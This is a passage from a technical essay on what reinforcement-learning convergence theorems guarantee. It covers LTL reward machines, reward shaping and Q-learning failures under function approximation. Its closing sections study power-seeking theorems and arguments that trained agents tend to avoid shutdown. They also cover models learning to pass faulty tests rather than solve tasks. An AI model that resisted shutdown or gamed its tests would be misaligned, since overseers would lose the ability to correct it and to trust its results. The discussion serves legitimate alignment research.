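The theorem rules out any general guarantee that softmax policy gradient finishes in a number of updates polynomial in |S| and 1/(1 − γ). However, it is a worst-case result for enormous environments, which need at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶ states, or 10¹² times that constant for γ = 0.99. It therefore doesn't imply that an office floor with 324 pairs will train slowly.

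This creates a conflict for the LTL reward schemes, which need discount factors (γ) near 1 for their optimality theorems to apply. A designer who raises γ to be more certain that the theorems apply also weakens the available guarantee that training will find the optimal policy.

The natural policy gradient avoids the lower bound by rescaling each step so that rare actions are no longer updated more slowly than common ones. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it finds an ε-optimal policy within 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. For ε = 0.1, that is 200,000 updates with γ = 0.99 and 200 billion with γ = 0.99999. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, which builds on the same idea. The upper bound still assumes exact knowledge of how good every action is, including actions the agent has hardly tried.

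Another common remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, equal to a constant τ times the entropy of the action probabilities. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, but this shortfall is relative to the best policy for the reward plus the bonus. With τ = 0.1, that policy takes the action worth 1.0 about 73% of the time and the action worth 0.9 about 27% of the time. The bonus is more harmful for the formula G safe, because even the best policy then sometimes takes the leaking action.

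### A robot that learns to stay put

Suppose a robot can cross a hazard or stay where it is. The reward is +1 for a successful crossing, −1 for a failed one, and 0 for staying put. An unskilled robot succeeds 20% of the time, so its average reward for crossing is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A skilled robot would succeed 95% of the time, for an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

Let w be the probability that the robot attempts a crossing and s the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected return is

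w(2s − 1).

The return's slope is 2w with respect to s, how well the robot crosses, and 2s − 1 with respect to w, how often it crosses. With s = 0.2, training makes the robot better at crossing but also makes it cross less often, which slows the improvement. A policy with w = 0 and s = 0.2 is a local optimum. Crossing slightly more often lowers the return, and getting slightly better at crossing doesn't change it, because the robot never crosses.

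Whether training ends up there depends on how quickly the skill develops. Suppose w and s each depend on one softmax parameter, the learning rate is 0.4, and the robot starts by crossing half the time. With exact updates, w falls only to about 0.34. After about 20 updates, s passes 0.5, which makes crossing worthwhile, and w rises again.

If the skill develops ten times more slowly, perhaps because crossing takes many coordinated moves, w falls to about 1 in 28,000, and s then takes more than half a million updates to reach 0.5. This is technically a plateau, because the softmax keeps w above 0. With sampled data it also becomes an exploration failure, because at that rate there is a 70% chance that 10,000 runs would include no crossing.

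Starting some training runs in the middle of the hazard would help, because the robot would then practise crossing however small w was. The convergence proofs include a starting condition for this reason. Without it, the designer may get a robot that never has an accident and never reaches the other side, even though the optimal policy for its reward crosses successfully 95% of the time.

### Rewards that arrive only at rare events

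Most of the LTL schemes give zero reward for a failed attempt, so they do not produce this trap by themselves. A crossing that succeeds 20% of the time would have a positive return. The trap comes back when the designer adds even a small penalty. If each move carries an energy penalty of 0.01 and an errand takes 20 moves, the penalty for an attempt is 0.2. The robot then has to succeed on more than 20% of its attempts before trying is better than standing still. An automaton that rewards only completion gives the robot no reward for getting closer to that success rate.

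Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Their reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, and the robot received a small penalty for applying force to its joints. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a neural-network method for continuous actions. After 30 million steps and more than three days of computation, the policy still performed no better than random.

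### Learning from imagined machine states

Toro Icarte and colleagues' remedy relies on the designer knowing the reward machine even when the environment is unknown. After every real move, a program works out what the reward and next machine state would have been from each possible machine state, and the agent learns from all of these cases.

Suppose the robot steps from (4,5) down into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for state u₀, "no coffee yet", where the move earns nothing. The counterfactual update also covers u₁, "carrying coffee", where the same move would have earned 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for that move in u₁ rises from 0 to 0.5 before the robot has fetched any coffee. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning with counterfactual updates still converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

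Their hierarchical alternative trains a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy earns a reward for completing its transition as soon as possible. The robot therefore goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter. More training does not correct this, because the lower-level policies are optimal for their own rewards.

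On HalfCheetah, the counterfactual version completed about nine laps per run by the end of training and the hierarchical version about six. The hierarchical version ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, while the counterfactual version learned to slow down first. The hierarchical version did better on a second task, in which the robot passed through a chain of positions and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last. It reached the last position in under 90 steps. The counterfactual version took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because considering a different machine state rarely uncovered a reward.

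For LTL automata, Voloshin and colleagues combined the same idea with eventual discounting, which discounts only when a run visits an accepting state. Replaying each run from other automaton states sped up learning in all their test environments except a driving simulator. Plotted runs of the final policies looked right, but the researchers did not measure satisfaction probabilities, and they describe measuring them outside finite environments as an open problem.

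The number of machine states becomes a problem when subtasks can come in any order. A machine that records which of eight boxes a robot has collected needs a state for each of the 256 possible subsets, and the boxes can be collected in 40,320 different orders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) instead learn one policy per subtask and a separate rule for choosing the order. To avoid the overshooting problem, they reduce the reward for a subtask when the way the robot completed it made the whole run longer.

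Each method had up to a million steps and ten random seeds. On a 10-by-10 grid, hierarchical learning was the fastest with two boxes but failed to converge with eight. The new method found an optimal policy in both cases, ahead of the counterfactual methods. On HalfCheetah, only the new method learned to reach four positions in any order. Without the adjustment for the length of the whole run, the robot again ran to the leftmost position without slowing down.

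More expressive reward machines also give the agent more states to explore. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory that the machine reads from the top. With a stack, the machine can express tasks such as finding a treasure in a maze and returning by exactly the same route. After 20 moves in four directions, the stack could hold any of about a trillion sequences. But a policy that uses only the top symbol can still be optimal in the maze, because that symbol determines the next move back. The policy then has to distinguish at most five cases of the stack, including the empty one.

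### Paying for progress through the automaton

Reusing moves does not help if the agent finds an easier source of reward first. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have to satisfy an LTL formula and also collect an ordinary reward. In the paper's FlatWorld environment, a dot has to visit red, green and yellow regions repeatedly without ever touching blue, and small purple regions give a bonus.

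The training reward is the ordinary reward plus a weight λ times the LTL reward. The paper proves that if λ is above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), every policy that is optimal for the sum is also optimal for the LTL part. Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and ε is the gap in LTL value between the best policies and all others, which the theorem assumes is positive. In practice the designer rarely knows ε, so the researchers searched for the best λ for each method.

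Their remedy, cycle experience replay, rewards partial progress. A program lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each run, it calculates what fraction of each path the agent covered and bases the reward on the highest fraction. For example, a run that visits red and then green has covered two thirds of the path red, green, yellow. Each transition counts only once between visits to an accepting state, so the agent cannot increase its reward by repeating it.

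The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run. ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv are simulated robot tasks. The first two rows use eventual discounting with counterfactual replay.

| Training reward | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL reward and ordinary reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LTL reward only | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Cycle replay and ordinary reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

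The first row shows that the theorem about λ implied little for the trained policies. In FlatWorld, the agent never completed the task but collected an average bonus of 103.4, compared with 45.3 under cycle replay. In ZonesEnv, where the ordinary reward is a penalty for entering hazard areas, it lost only 3.8 points, compared with 27.8 under cycle replay. Like the robot that stayed put, it mostly avoided the hazards and achieved nothing.

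Removing the ordinary reward helped in two environments but not in ZonesEnv, so distraction by that reward was only part of the problem. The weight λ also mattered. Even with cycle replay, the FlatWorld agent made no accepting visits with λ = 100 and about two per run with λ = 300.

These figures come from the best policies found during training, and two accepting visits in a finite run do not establish that the visits would continue forever. The figures do show a large difference in what training found. In both robot environments, cycle replay also rewarded the agent for getting closer to its next target, but denser rewards were not enough by themselves. Two older methods that score how nearly a run satisfies the formula also gave frequent feedback, and their agents made no accepting visits.

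### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding progress carries a risk of its own. In their work on LTL constraints, Voloshin and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit such "breadcrumbs" in ways the designer did not anticipate. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids changing the optimal policies. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and replaces the reward r for a move from s to s′ with

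r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). This requires γ below 1, bounded potentials, and a potential of 0 in final states. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies and the gaps between policies' returns stay the same. Partial credit can change different policies' returns by different amounts, which is why the robot that collected 19 parcels and never locked the storeroom could keep 95% of the reward. If γ is 1 between accepting visits, as some LTL schemes allow, the leftover potential of a run that stalls forever does not shrink to 0, and the argument no longer holds.

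Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically from the reward machine. For the coffee errand with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 while it carries coffee, and 0 at the end. The robot then earns 0.09 for each step it waits without coffee and 0.1 for each step it waits while carrying it. The potentials raise the return of the four-move route by 0.9, from 0.729 to 1.629.

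Breaking a decoration before getting coffee now earns 0.9 immediately, because it ends the task. Waiting forever without coffee also returns 0.9 in total, so the two options are still tied, as they were when both were worth 0. But if a Q-learner's estimates all start at 0, its first update targets are 0.9 for breaking a decoration and 0.09 for an ordinary move. It will tend to break decorations until it finds something better by exploring.

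Shaping can therefore change the policy that training has reached when it stops. For Q-learning with a table, shaping is equivalent to keeping the original reward and adding Φ(s) to each starting estimate. The shaped learner and the one with adjusted estimates make identical corrections, and they rank actions identically because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all their estimates at 2, so for the coffee errand, shaping was equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it, much closer to the true values, which are at most 1.

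Policy-gradient training that uses the full return of each completed run benefits less from shaping. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return after a state s, and because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the average update stays the same. Shaping can make the updates less noisy, but it cannot move the policy off a plateau if the gradient is exact. It can have a larger effect when the algorithm cuts runs short or relies on learned value estimates.

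In experiments on the grids, shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning and its counterfactual version, but it made hierarchical learning worse for reasons the researchers could not establish. In a continuous environment with moving balls, where neural networks replaced the table, shaping lowered the performance of all three methods when one network had to learn ten tasks.

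## What changes when an approximation replaces the table

The proofs that Q-learning converges assume a table with a separate estimate for each state-action pair. They need four conditions, and two of them fail once a neural network or another function approximator replaces the table:

| Condition | With a table | With a function approximator |
|---|---|---|
| Every state-action pair has its own estimate | Holds | Fails, because pairs share parameters |
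| The agent tries every pair infinitely often | Holds if the agent keeps exploring and can always return to every state | Usually fails, because there are too many states to visit even once |
| The learning rates add up to infinity, and their squares to a finite number | Designer's choice | Designer's choice |
| Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1 | Designer's choice | Designer's choice |

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) calls the conditions on visits and learning rates mild, which is fair for the office floor's table of 432 entries.

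### Why errors shrink in a table

Suppose no estimate is off by more than 0.5, and γ is 0.9. An update's target is the reward plus 0.9 times the highest estimate in the next state, so on average it is off by at most 0.45. The update moves one entry towards this target and leaves the others unchanged. After enough updates to every entry, the largest error falls to about 0.45, then to about 0.405, and eventually to 0.

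When estimates share parameters, an update that corrects one can make another worse. Suppose a single parameter w gives the estimates for two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the run, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is positive, an update in the first state raises both w and the target, while an update in the second state lowers w. If the training data contain the first state more than five times as often as the second, w grows without limit.

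An agent that learns only from its own runs would visit these two states equally often, and w would shrink to 0. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, study this kind of agent when its estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action. They prove that if the agent explores in a suitable way, the average squared size of the weights eventually falls below a fixed limit. For a table, they prove that the average squared error of the estimates falls to 0. The result for weighted sums is much weaker because it limits only the size of the weights and implies nothing about the policy. It also assumes that an agent moving at random can get from any state to any other. The coffee errand meets this assumption only if training resets the robot after each delivery.

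A stronger proof exists for estimating the values of one fixed policy. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this proof does not carry over to Q-learning with a neural network, because the update takes a maximum.

### Accurate values and the wrong action

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show how badly a policy can turn out even when the estimates stay bounded and fit the data perfectly. Their basic algorithm knows the environment and alternates two steps:

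1. **Evaluation.** It fits the estimated state values to the true values under the current policy, giving each state a weight equal to how often the policy visits it.
2. **Greedy improvement.** In each state, it switches the policy to the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated value of the next state.

Their examples are easy to picture as a robot in a hall that can go left or right. On the left it passes through a blue room and then a green room. On the right it passes through a green room and then a blue room. The approximator has one value for both blue rooms and one for both green rooms. Going right is always worth 2 in total and going left 0. The three examples differ only in the rewards for leaving the first and second room on each route:

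| Example | Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | Estimates while the policy goes left | Estimates while the policy goes right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, +1 | −1, +3 | left 0, right 1 | left 3, right 2 | Switches forever |
| Two outcomes | +1, −1 | +3, −1 | left 0, right −1 | left −1, right 2 | Depends on the start |
| Worst case | +1, −1 | −1, +3 | left 0, right −1 | left 3, right 2 | Always ends up going left |

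In the worst case, the robot's current policy is to go right. The green room there is worth 2, because rewards of −1 and +3 are still to come, and the blue room is worth 3. Both values are correct. But the left route begins with a blue room, so going left also appears to be worth 3, and the policy switches. On the left, the blue room is worth 0 and the green room −1. The right route begins with a green room, so going right now appears to be worth −1, and the policy never switches back.

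In the example with two outcomes, a policy that initially goes right more than a quarter of the time ends up always going right, and any other policy ends up going left.

The approximator can evaluate either route without error, because each route has one room of each colour and two numbers are enough. It can also represent the optimal policy, since the robot goes right whenever the green value is above the blue one. In the oscillating example and the worst case, however, the correct values for the right-hand route are 2 for green and 3 for blue, which send the robot left. The evaluation step fits the blue value to the room the robot visits, and the improvement step then uses it for a room the robot does not visit. If each room had its own entry, an occasional trip to the left would show that the blue room there is worth 0.

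Young and Sutton found similar behaviour in algorithms that learn from sampled runs. They ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which use learned value estimates to adjust the policy's action probabilities, 30 times each. In the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic methods settled on a mixed policy under which both actions had equal value estimates. This happens when the robot goes right half the time, which gives an average return of 1 instead of 2.

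All three algorithms consistently ended up going left in the worst case. Q-learning first moved towards the better action and then dropped it as its estimates became more accurate, so a designer who stopped training earlier would have had a better policy.

Policy-gradient training that uses the full return of each completed run does not have this problem. It follows the slope of the return itself, so if it reaches the best policy the formula can represent, it can stay there. It can still stall on a plateau or fail to explore.

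### Three endings from one start

In these examples the approximator cannot represent the true values of all the rooms at once. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ϵ-greedy Exploration*, found failures even without this limitation. Their task has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, and the estimates are weighted sums of features, with two parameters. They chose the features so that one setting of the parameters gives exactly the optimal values.

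They trained a linear version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that normally uses a neural network. Like the original, it learned from a store of recent moves and computed its targets from an older copy of the parameters. It took a random action 5% of the time. Three runs started from the same parameters, for which the greedy policy was already optimal, and each ended differently. The rewards and transition probabilities they published give the final policies these values:

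| End of the run | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 2.58 | 1.91 |
| A suboptimal policy | 0.39 | −0.55 |
| Endless switching between two suboptimal policies | −1.34 and −2.38 | −1.52 and −2.76 |

Two of the three runs therefore finished with a much worse policy than they started with, even though the approximator could represent the right answer.

Gopalan and Thoppe explain this by treating the two parameters as a point on a plane. The plane divides into four wedge-shaped regions, one for each greedy policy. The greedy policy determines which states the agent visits, and so what data it learns from. Within a region, the average update moves the point towards a fixed target. When the point crosses into another region, the target changes abruptly.

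If a region contains its own target, the point can settle there. This is true of the regions for the optimal policy, whose target is the correct parameter setting, and for the policy worth 0.39. In the other two regions, each target lies on the far side of their shared boundary, so updates push the point back and forth across it. The point closes in on one place on the boundary, while the greedy policy keeps switching. Gopalan and Thoppe call this a sliding-mode attractor.

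A theorem shows that bounded parameters can only end up in sets that this analysis identifies. It covers Q-learning with linear estimates when the agent draws its data from the long-run behaviour of its current policy, an idealised version of DQN's replay buffer. The attractor a run reaches can depend on the random samples, so a different random seed may give a different policy.

In 1999 Richard Sutton asked what could be guaranteed about the quality of the solution found by a related algorithm, whose parameters seemed to "chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". In the example with three endings, the two alternating policies are the worst of the four.

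In another example, the only attractor belongs to the worst policy. Every run ends at that policy, and more data makes this more certain. The published values from the first state are −0.34 for the best policy and −4.36 for the worst. The features in this example cannot represent the optimal values.

These traps don't occur with a table. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the average update in every region then reduces the largest error, so the changes of direction at the boundaries are harmless.

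### Values that no single policy could earn

The Q-learning update uses the estimate for the highest-valued action in the next state, which assumes that the agent can choose that action. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, show that with function approximation, the assumptions behind different estimates may be incompatible. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

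In their example, an agent can move through four states in order by choosing "continue", and continuing in the last state gives a reward of 2. In the first state it can instead choose "stop", which gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking it directly to the last state. With the features used, raising the estimated value of continuing in state 2 lowers the estimate for continuing in state 3. No setting of the parameters makes the agent continue in both, so it cannot earn a return of 2.

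The best representable policy stops in the first state and continues in the last, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning settles on a policy that earns only 0.3. The estimate for continuing in state 2 is based on the agent also continuing in state 3, but updates that raise the estimate for one state undermine the estimate for the other. The resulting compromise makes the agent stop in the last state too.

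Lu and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the best representable policy if it records which choices each estimate depends on. The algorithm stores its values in a table and keeps many alternative sets of choices, so it is impractical for large networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exact record with a penalty for inconsistent choices and a limited search. This improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, which is evidence that the bias also affects deep networks.

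### How much a small error can cost

If training does produce accurate values, a classical theorem limits the damage from the remaining error. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, suppose that every state's estimated value is within ε of its optimal value. The agent acts greedily on these estimates. Its return from any state is then at most

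2γε / (1 − γ)

below the optimum.

The agent compares actions by their reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so its estimate for each action is off by at most γε. It may therefore choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best one. It can make such a mistake at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound 2γε/(1 − γ). If the agent estimates the values of actions instead of states, as in Q-learning, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

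For a task such as F office, with a reward of 1 on arrival, all values lie between 0 and 1. The bound for states then gives:

| Discount factor | Largest possible loss by the bound if ε = 0.01 | Error needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | 200 | 0.000005 |

No policy can lose more than 1, and the bound already exceeds that at γ = 0.99. It therefore rules nothing out, even though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as "pessimistic but finite".

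The worst case can happen in a very simple task. Suppose the robot is one step from the office and can either enter or wait. With γ = 0.99, entering is worth 1, and waiting once before entering is worth 0.99. If the estimates are 0.994 for entering and 0.996 for waiting, each is off by 0.006, and the robot waits. Its state and estimates stay the same, so it waits forever and gets a return of 0 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9999, errors just above 0.00005 are enough to cause this.

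This conflicts with the reward schemes for LTL, whose theorems require γ close to 1. The jammed door that opens once in 1,000 pushes required a γ of about 0.9999. At that value, the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the estimates are accurate to about five parts in a million.

Lowering γ tightens the bound but makes success and failure harder to tell apart. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss need not mean that the agent nearly succeeded. If the office is 50 moves away and γ is 0.9, reaching it is worth only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so a policy that never arrives is within 0.006 of the optimum.

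The designer also has to know ε, which depends on the unknown optimal values. Singh and Yee instead use δ, the largest mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which can be computed or estimated from data. Since ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), the bound becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198.

Both versions depend on the largest error over all states, while training usually reduces an average over the states in its data. In Young and Sutton's worst case, when the robot goes right, the error is 0 for the rooms it visits but 3 for the blue room on the left, and that room determines what the robot does next.

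### Why deep networks often succeed anyway

One objection is that these examples are tiny and artificial, while deep networks have learned hard tasks. In 2015, DQN often matched professional human game testers on Atari games. The gains that Levina and colleagues (2025) reported on unordered tasks and Chen and colleagues (2026) reported on long visual tasks also support this objection.

Young and Sutton's tests with DQN support part of the objection. They gave each room a separate range of inputs and trained networks with one hidden layer. With four hidden units, the network learned to go right in all three examples, though slowly in the worst case. With two units, it could not give every room its own value. In the worst case, 23 of 30 runs settled on estimates that favour going left, and the other seven kept switching. In the example with two outcomes, however, every run eventually found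 the better action, including many that had first approached the worse one.

Spare capacity may explain much of the success on benchmarks. Young and Sutton point out that an Atari game occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the parameters of a leading agent at the time took up more than 4,000 kilobytes. An agent in a real building has no such spare capacity, because the building has far more detail than any network can represent. Young and Sutton also warn that large networks are not necessarily safe, since training never fits the values perfectly.

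Later theory has settled some questions but not the main one. Liu and colleagues' result makes runaway parameters less of a worry, at least for linear estimates and suitable exploration. But the traps that Gopalan and Thoppe found all have bounded parameters, so avoiding divergence does not remove them. *Does DQN Learn?*, a later version of their work, appeared in a control theory journal in April 2026 (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2026). Gopalan and Thoppe doubt that methods which fail with linear estimates will be reliable with more complicated ones. However, a two-state example cannot show how common such traps are in a large network.

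In their slides for *Does DQN Learn?*, Thoppe and Gopalan quote a 2024 study by Patterson and colleagues, who saw occasional catastrophic failures of deep Q-networks (DQN) in nearly every environment they tested. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew away. In a grid world with a cliff, some agents stayed in a corner forever and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

Even when training succeeds, the learned policy can perform much worse than the agent's best earlier behaviour. Berseth compared DQN's learned policy with the best 5% of the experience the agent generated during training. In a deterministic version of Space Invaders, the learned policy scored far lower. The gap remained when the comparison used only experience still in the agent's store of recent moves, so the agent had access to better behaviour than it learned.

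Good average results show that a training method is useful, but they do not show that any particular run came close to the optimum, which is what the translation theorems require. They are also weak evidence about rare failures. If ten training runs with different random seeds all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

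## What optimal-policy theorems predict about trained AI systems

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI also use theorems about optimal policies. Some researchers had speculated that a capable agent would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown whatever its task, because both help with almost any task. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea and proved that in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Like the guarantees for LTL rewards, this result may not apply to real systems, because training may find a policy that is not optimal.

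### Why most rewards favour survival

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, it meets a ghost and dies at once. If it goes right, it can end the game at a cherry or at an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings:

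| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases. If a reward function makes death the best ending, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. So for each reward function that makes death optimal, at least two make survival optimal. If a living Pac-Man could reach 99 endings, the ratio would be 99 to 1. The general theorem applies to environments with symmetries that allow such swaps.

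"Power" here is a technical term for the highest value an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over a wide range of reward functions. If the value of each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with one remaining ending has a power of 1/2, a state with two has 2/3, and a state with 99 has 0.99. An agent seeks power if its actions lead to states with high power.

"Most" also refers to a share of the permuted reward functions, not to the probability that a designer will write one of them. The behavior that most reward functions favor can reverse depending on what the reward is based on. Turner and Tadepalli's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it first climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most of them make it optimal to climb down. If they depend only on the first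 action, four out of five orderings make some other action optimal, and the player dies. Predicting a real agent's behavior therefore requires knowing what its reward depends on.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli wanted a result that did not require optimal policies, since trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and ends in one of two sets of outcomes, A or B, with probabilities p(A | θ) and p(B | θ). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

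if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

In the Pac-Man example, A contains death, B contains the two fruits, and φ swaps the values of death and the cherry. If n different permutations have this property and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n settings favour B for each one that favours A. This follows from the same counting argument as before, because each permutation maps the settings that favour A onto an equally large set that favours B, and these n sets do not overlap.

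Many procedures besides maximising reward are retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter θ can redirect their choices. For example, a learner might try first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with some random exploration, and then adopt the one with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the reward functions that make this learner more likely to learn one of the other four actions than "down" are at least four times as numerous as those that make "down" more likely. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing θ never changes its choice.

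A procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random also counts as retargetable. It survives two times out of three under every setting, so no setting makes death more likely than survival, and the condition holds trivially. Nobody would worry about such an agent gaining control of anything. Retargetability therefore implies that an agent tends to end up in the larger set of outcomes, but not that it is competent enough for this tendency to be dangerous.

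The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular training method is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful methods will be, because a method is useful when people can direct it to many different tasks. But a training run that gets stuck can fail to respond to a change in the reward. If a robot learns to stay put because its early attempts at crossing a hazard failed, moving the reward from one place on the far side to another changes the optimal policy but may still leave the robot where it is.

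In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one the designer used. The goal could be any reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They call the set of these functions the training-compatible goal set.

Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or continue to one of four outcomes, none of which occurred in training. The training data do not constrain the values of these five outcomes, so swapping their values produces other goals that fit the data equally well. By the same counting argument, continuing is better than shutting down under four out of five orderings. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

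The argument assumes that the agent has a goal of this form, that training picks the goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and that the agent acts optimally for it in the new situation. The agent need not pursue the designer's reward. The uniform choice is the least plausible assumption, because neural networks learn some patterns much more readily than others, and including shutdown in the training data makes the value the goal assigns to shutdown less arbitrary.

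### Turner's argument about reward

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" loosely, as if it described what a trained agent pursues. They cite Turner's separate 2022 argument against this assumption. He argued that policy-gradient methods such as PPO generally do not produce "reward optimisers", meaning agents that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if they could have only one.

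Convergence theorems guarantee a reward-optimal policy only under conditions that amount to exhaustive exploration. An agent that tries every action often enough will find any large reward in the world, and its value estimates will reflect that reward even at its starting point. If a drug on another continent gave an enormous reward, the agent would have to end up travelling there. The convergence theorems for policy gradients require something similar, because they assume exact gradients.

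Real training doesn't meet that condition, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems are irrelevant to real agents and that we should look at what an update does. An update strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot never presses the button itself, no update strengthens a tendency to press it. The robot may later learn exactly how the button works and still have no such tendency.

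Turner argues that training won't necessarily end up selecting a policy that pursues reward, even though it selects policies with high reward, because it selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the building, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced animals that pursue food, status and company.

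These premises refute the claim that learning theory guarantees a reward optimiser, but they do not establish Turner's stronger conclusion that reward will not be a trained agent's main motive. If reward and red objects always occur together in training, the data do not favour either explanation of the robot's success. What the robot does when one appears without the other then depends on what was easier for the network to learn.

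### Replies to Turner

Some agents are built to pursue reward. A planner with a model of its environment can predict the reward from actions it has never tried and choose the plan with the highest predicted total. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of the world, would seize control of its own reward, but regards AIXI as irrelevant because no practical training method comes close to it. Many practical planners search for actions that a learned network scores highly, so they maximise the network's estimates. How well the optimal policy for the true reward describes these planners depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much of the decision comes from search.

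Another reply is that training stops short of the optimum but will get closer as developers train for longer. On this view, training also does not select equally for reward and the things that usually accompany it once the two separate. Suppose that in 1% of programming tasks the tests accept a wrong answer, and that a model sometimes solves the task and sometimes does whatever passes the tests. If the second approach earns 0.01 more on average, each natural-gradient update with a step size of 0.4 multiplies its odds against the first by e^0.004. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, it becomes equally common after about 1,700 updates. A small difference in reward can therefore decide the outcome of a long run, provided the higher-reward approach appears in the samples.

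A model can pass faulty tests without representing its grader. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, describes the extreme case of a policy that has memorised a good action for every training environment. This policy gets the highest possible reward without any concept of reward, so even unlimited training on a fixed set of tasks need not produce reward-seeking.

Memorising becomes less effective when training covers many different tasks. In the toy model of this, an AI system sometimes reasons about how to get reward in each environment and sometimes uses a local skill. Both approaches improve with practice and could eventually succeed every time. Suppose practice at reward-seeking transfers 10% of its benefit to each other environment, and practice at a local skill transfers 1%. With 100 environments, reward-seeking then improves about 10.9 times as fast as it would in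 a single environment, and the local skills only about twice as fast.

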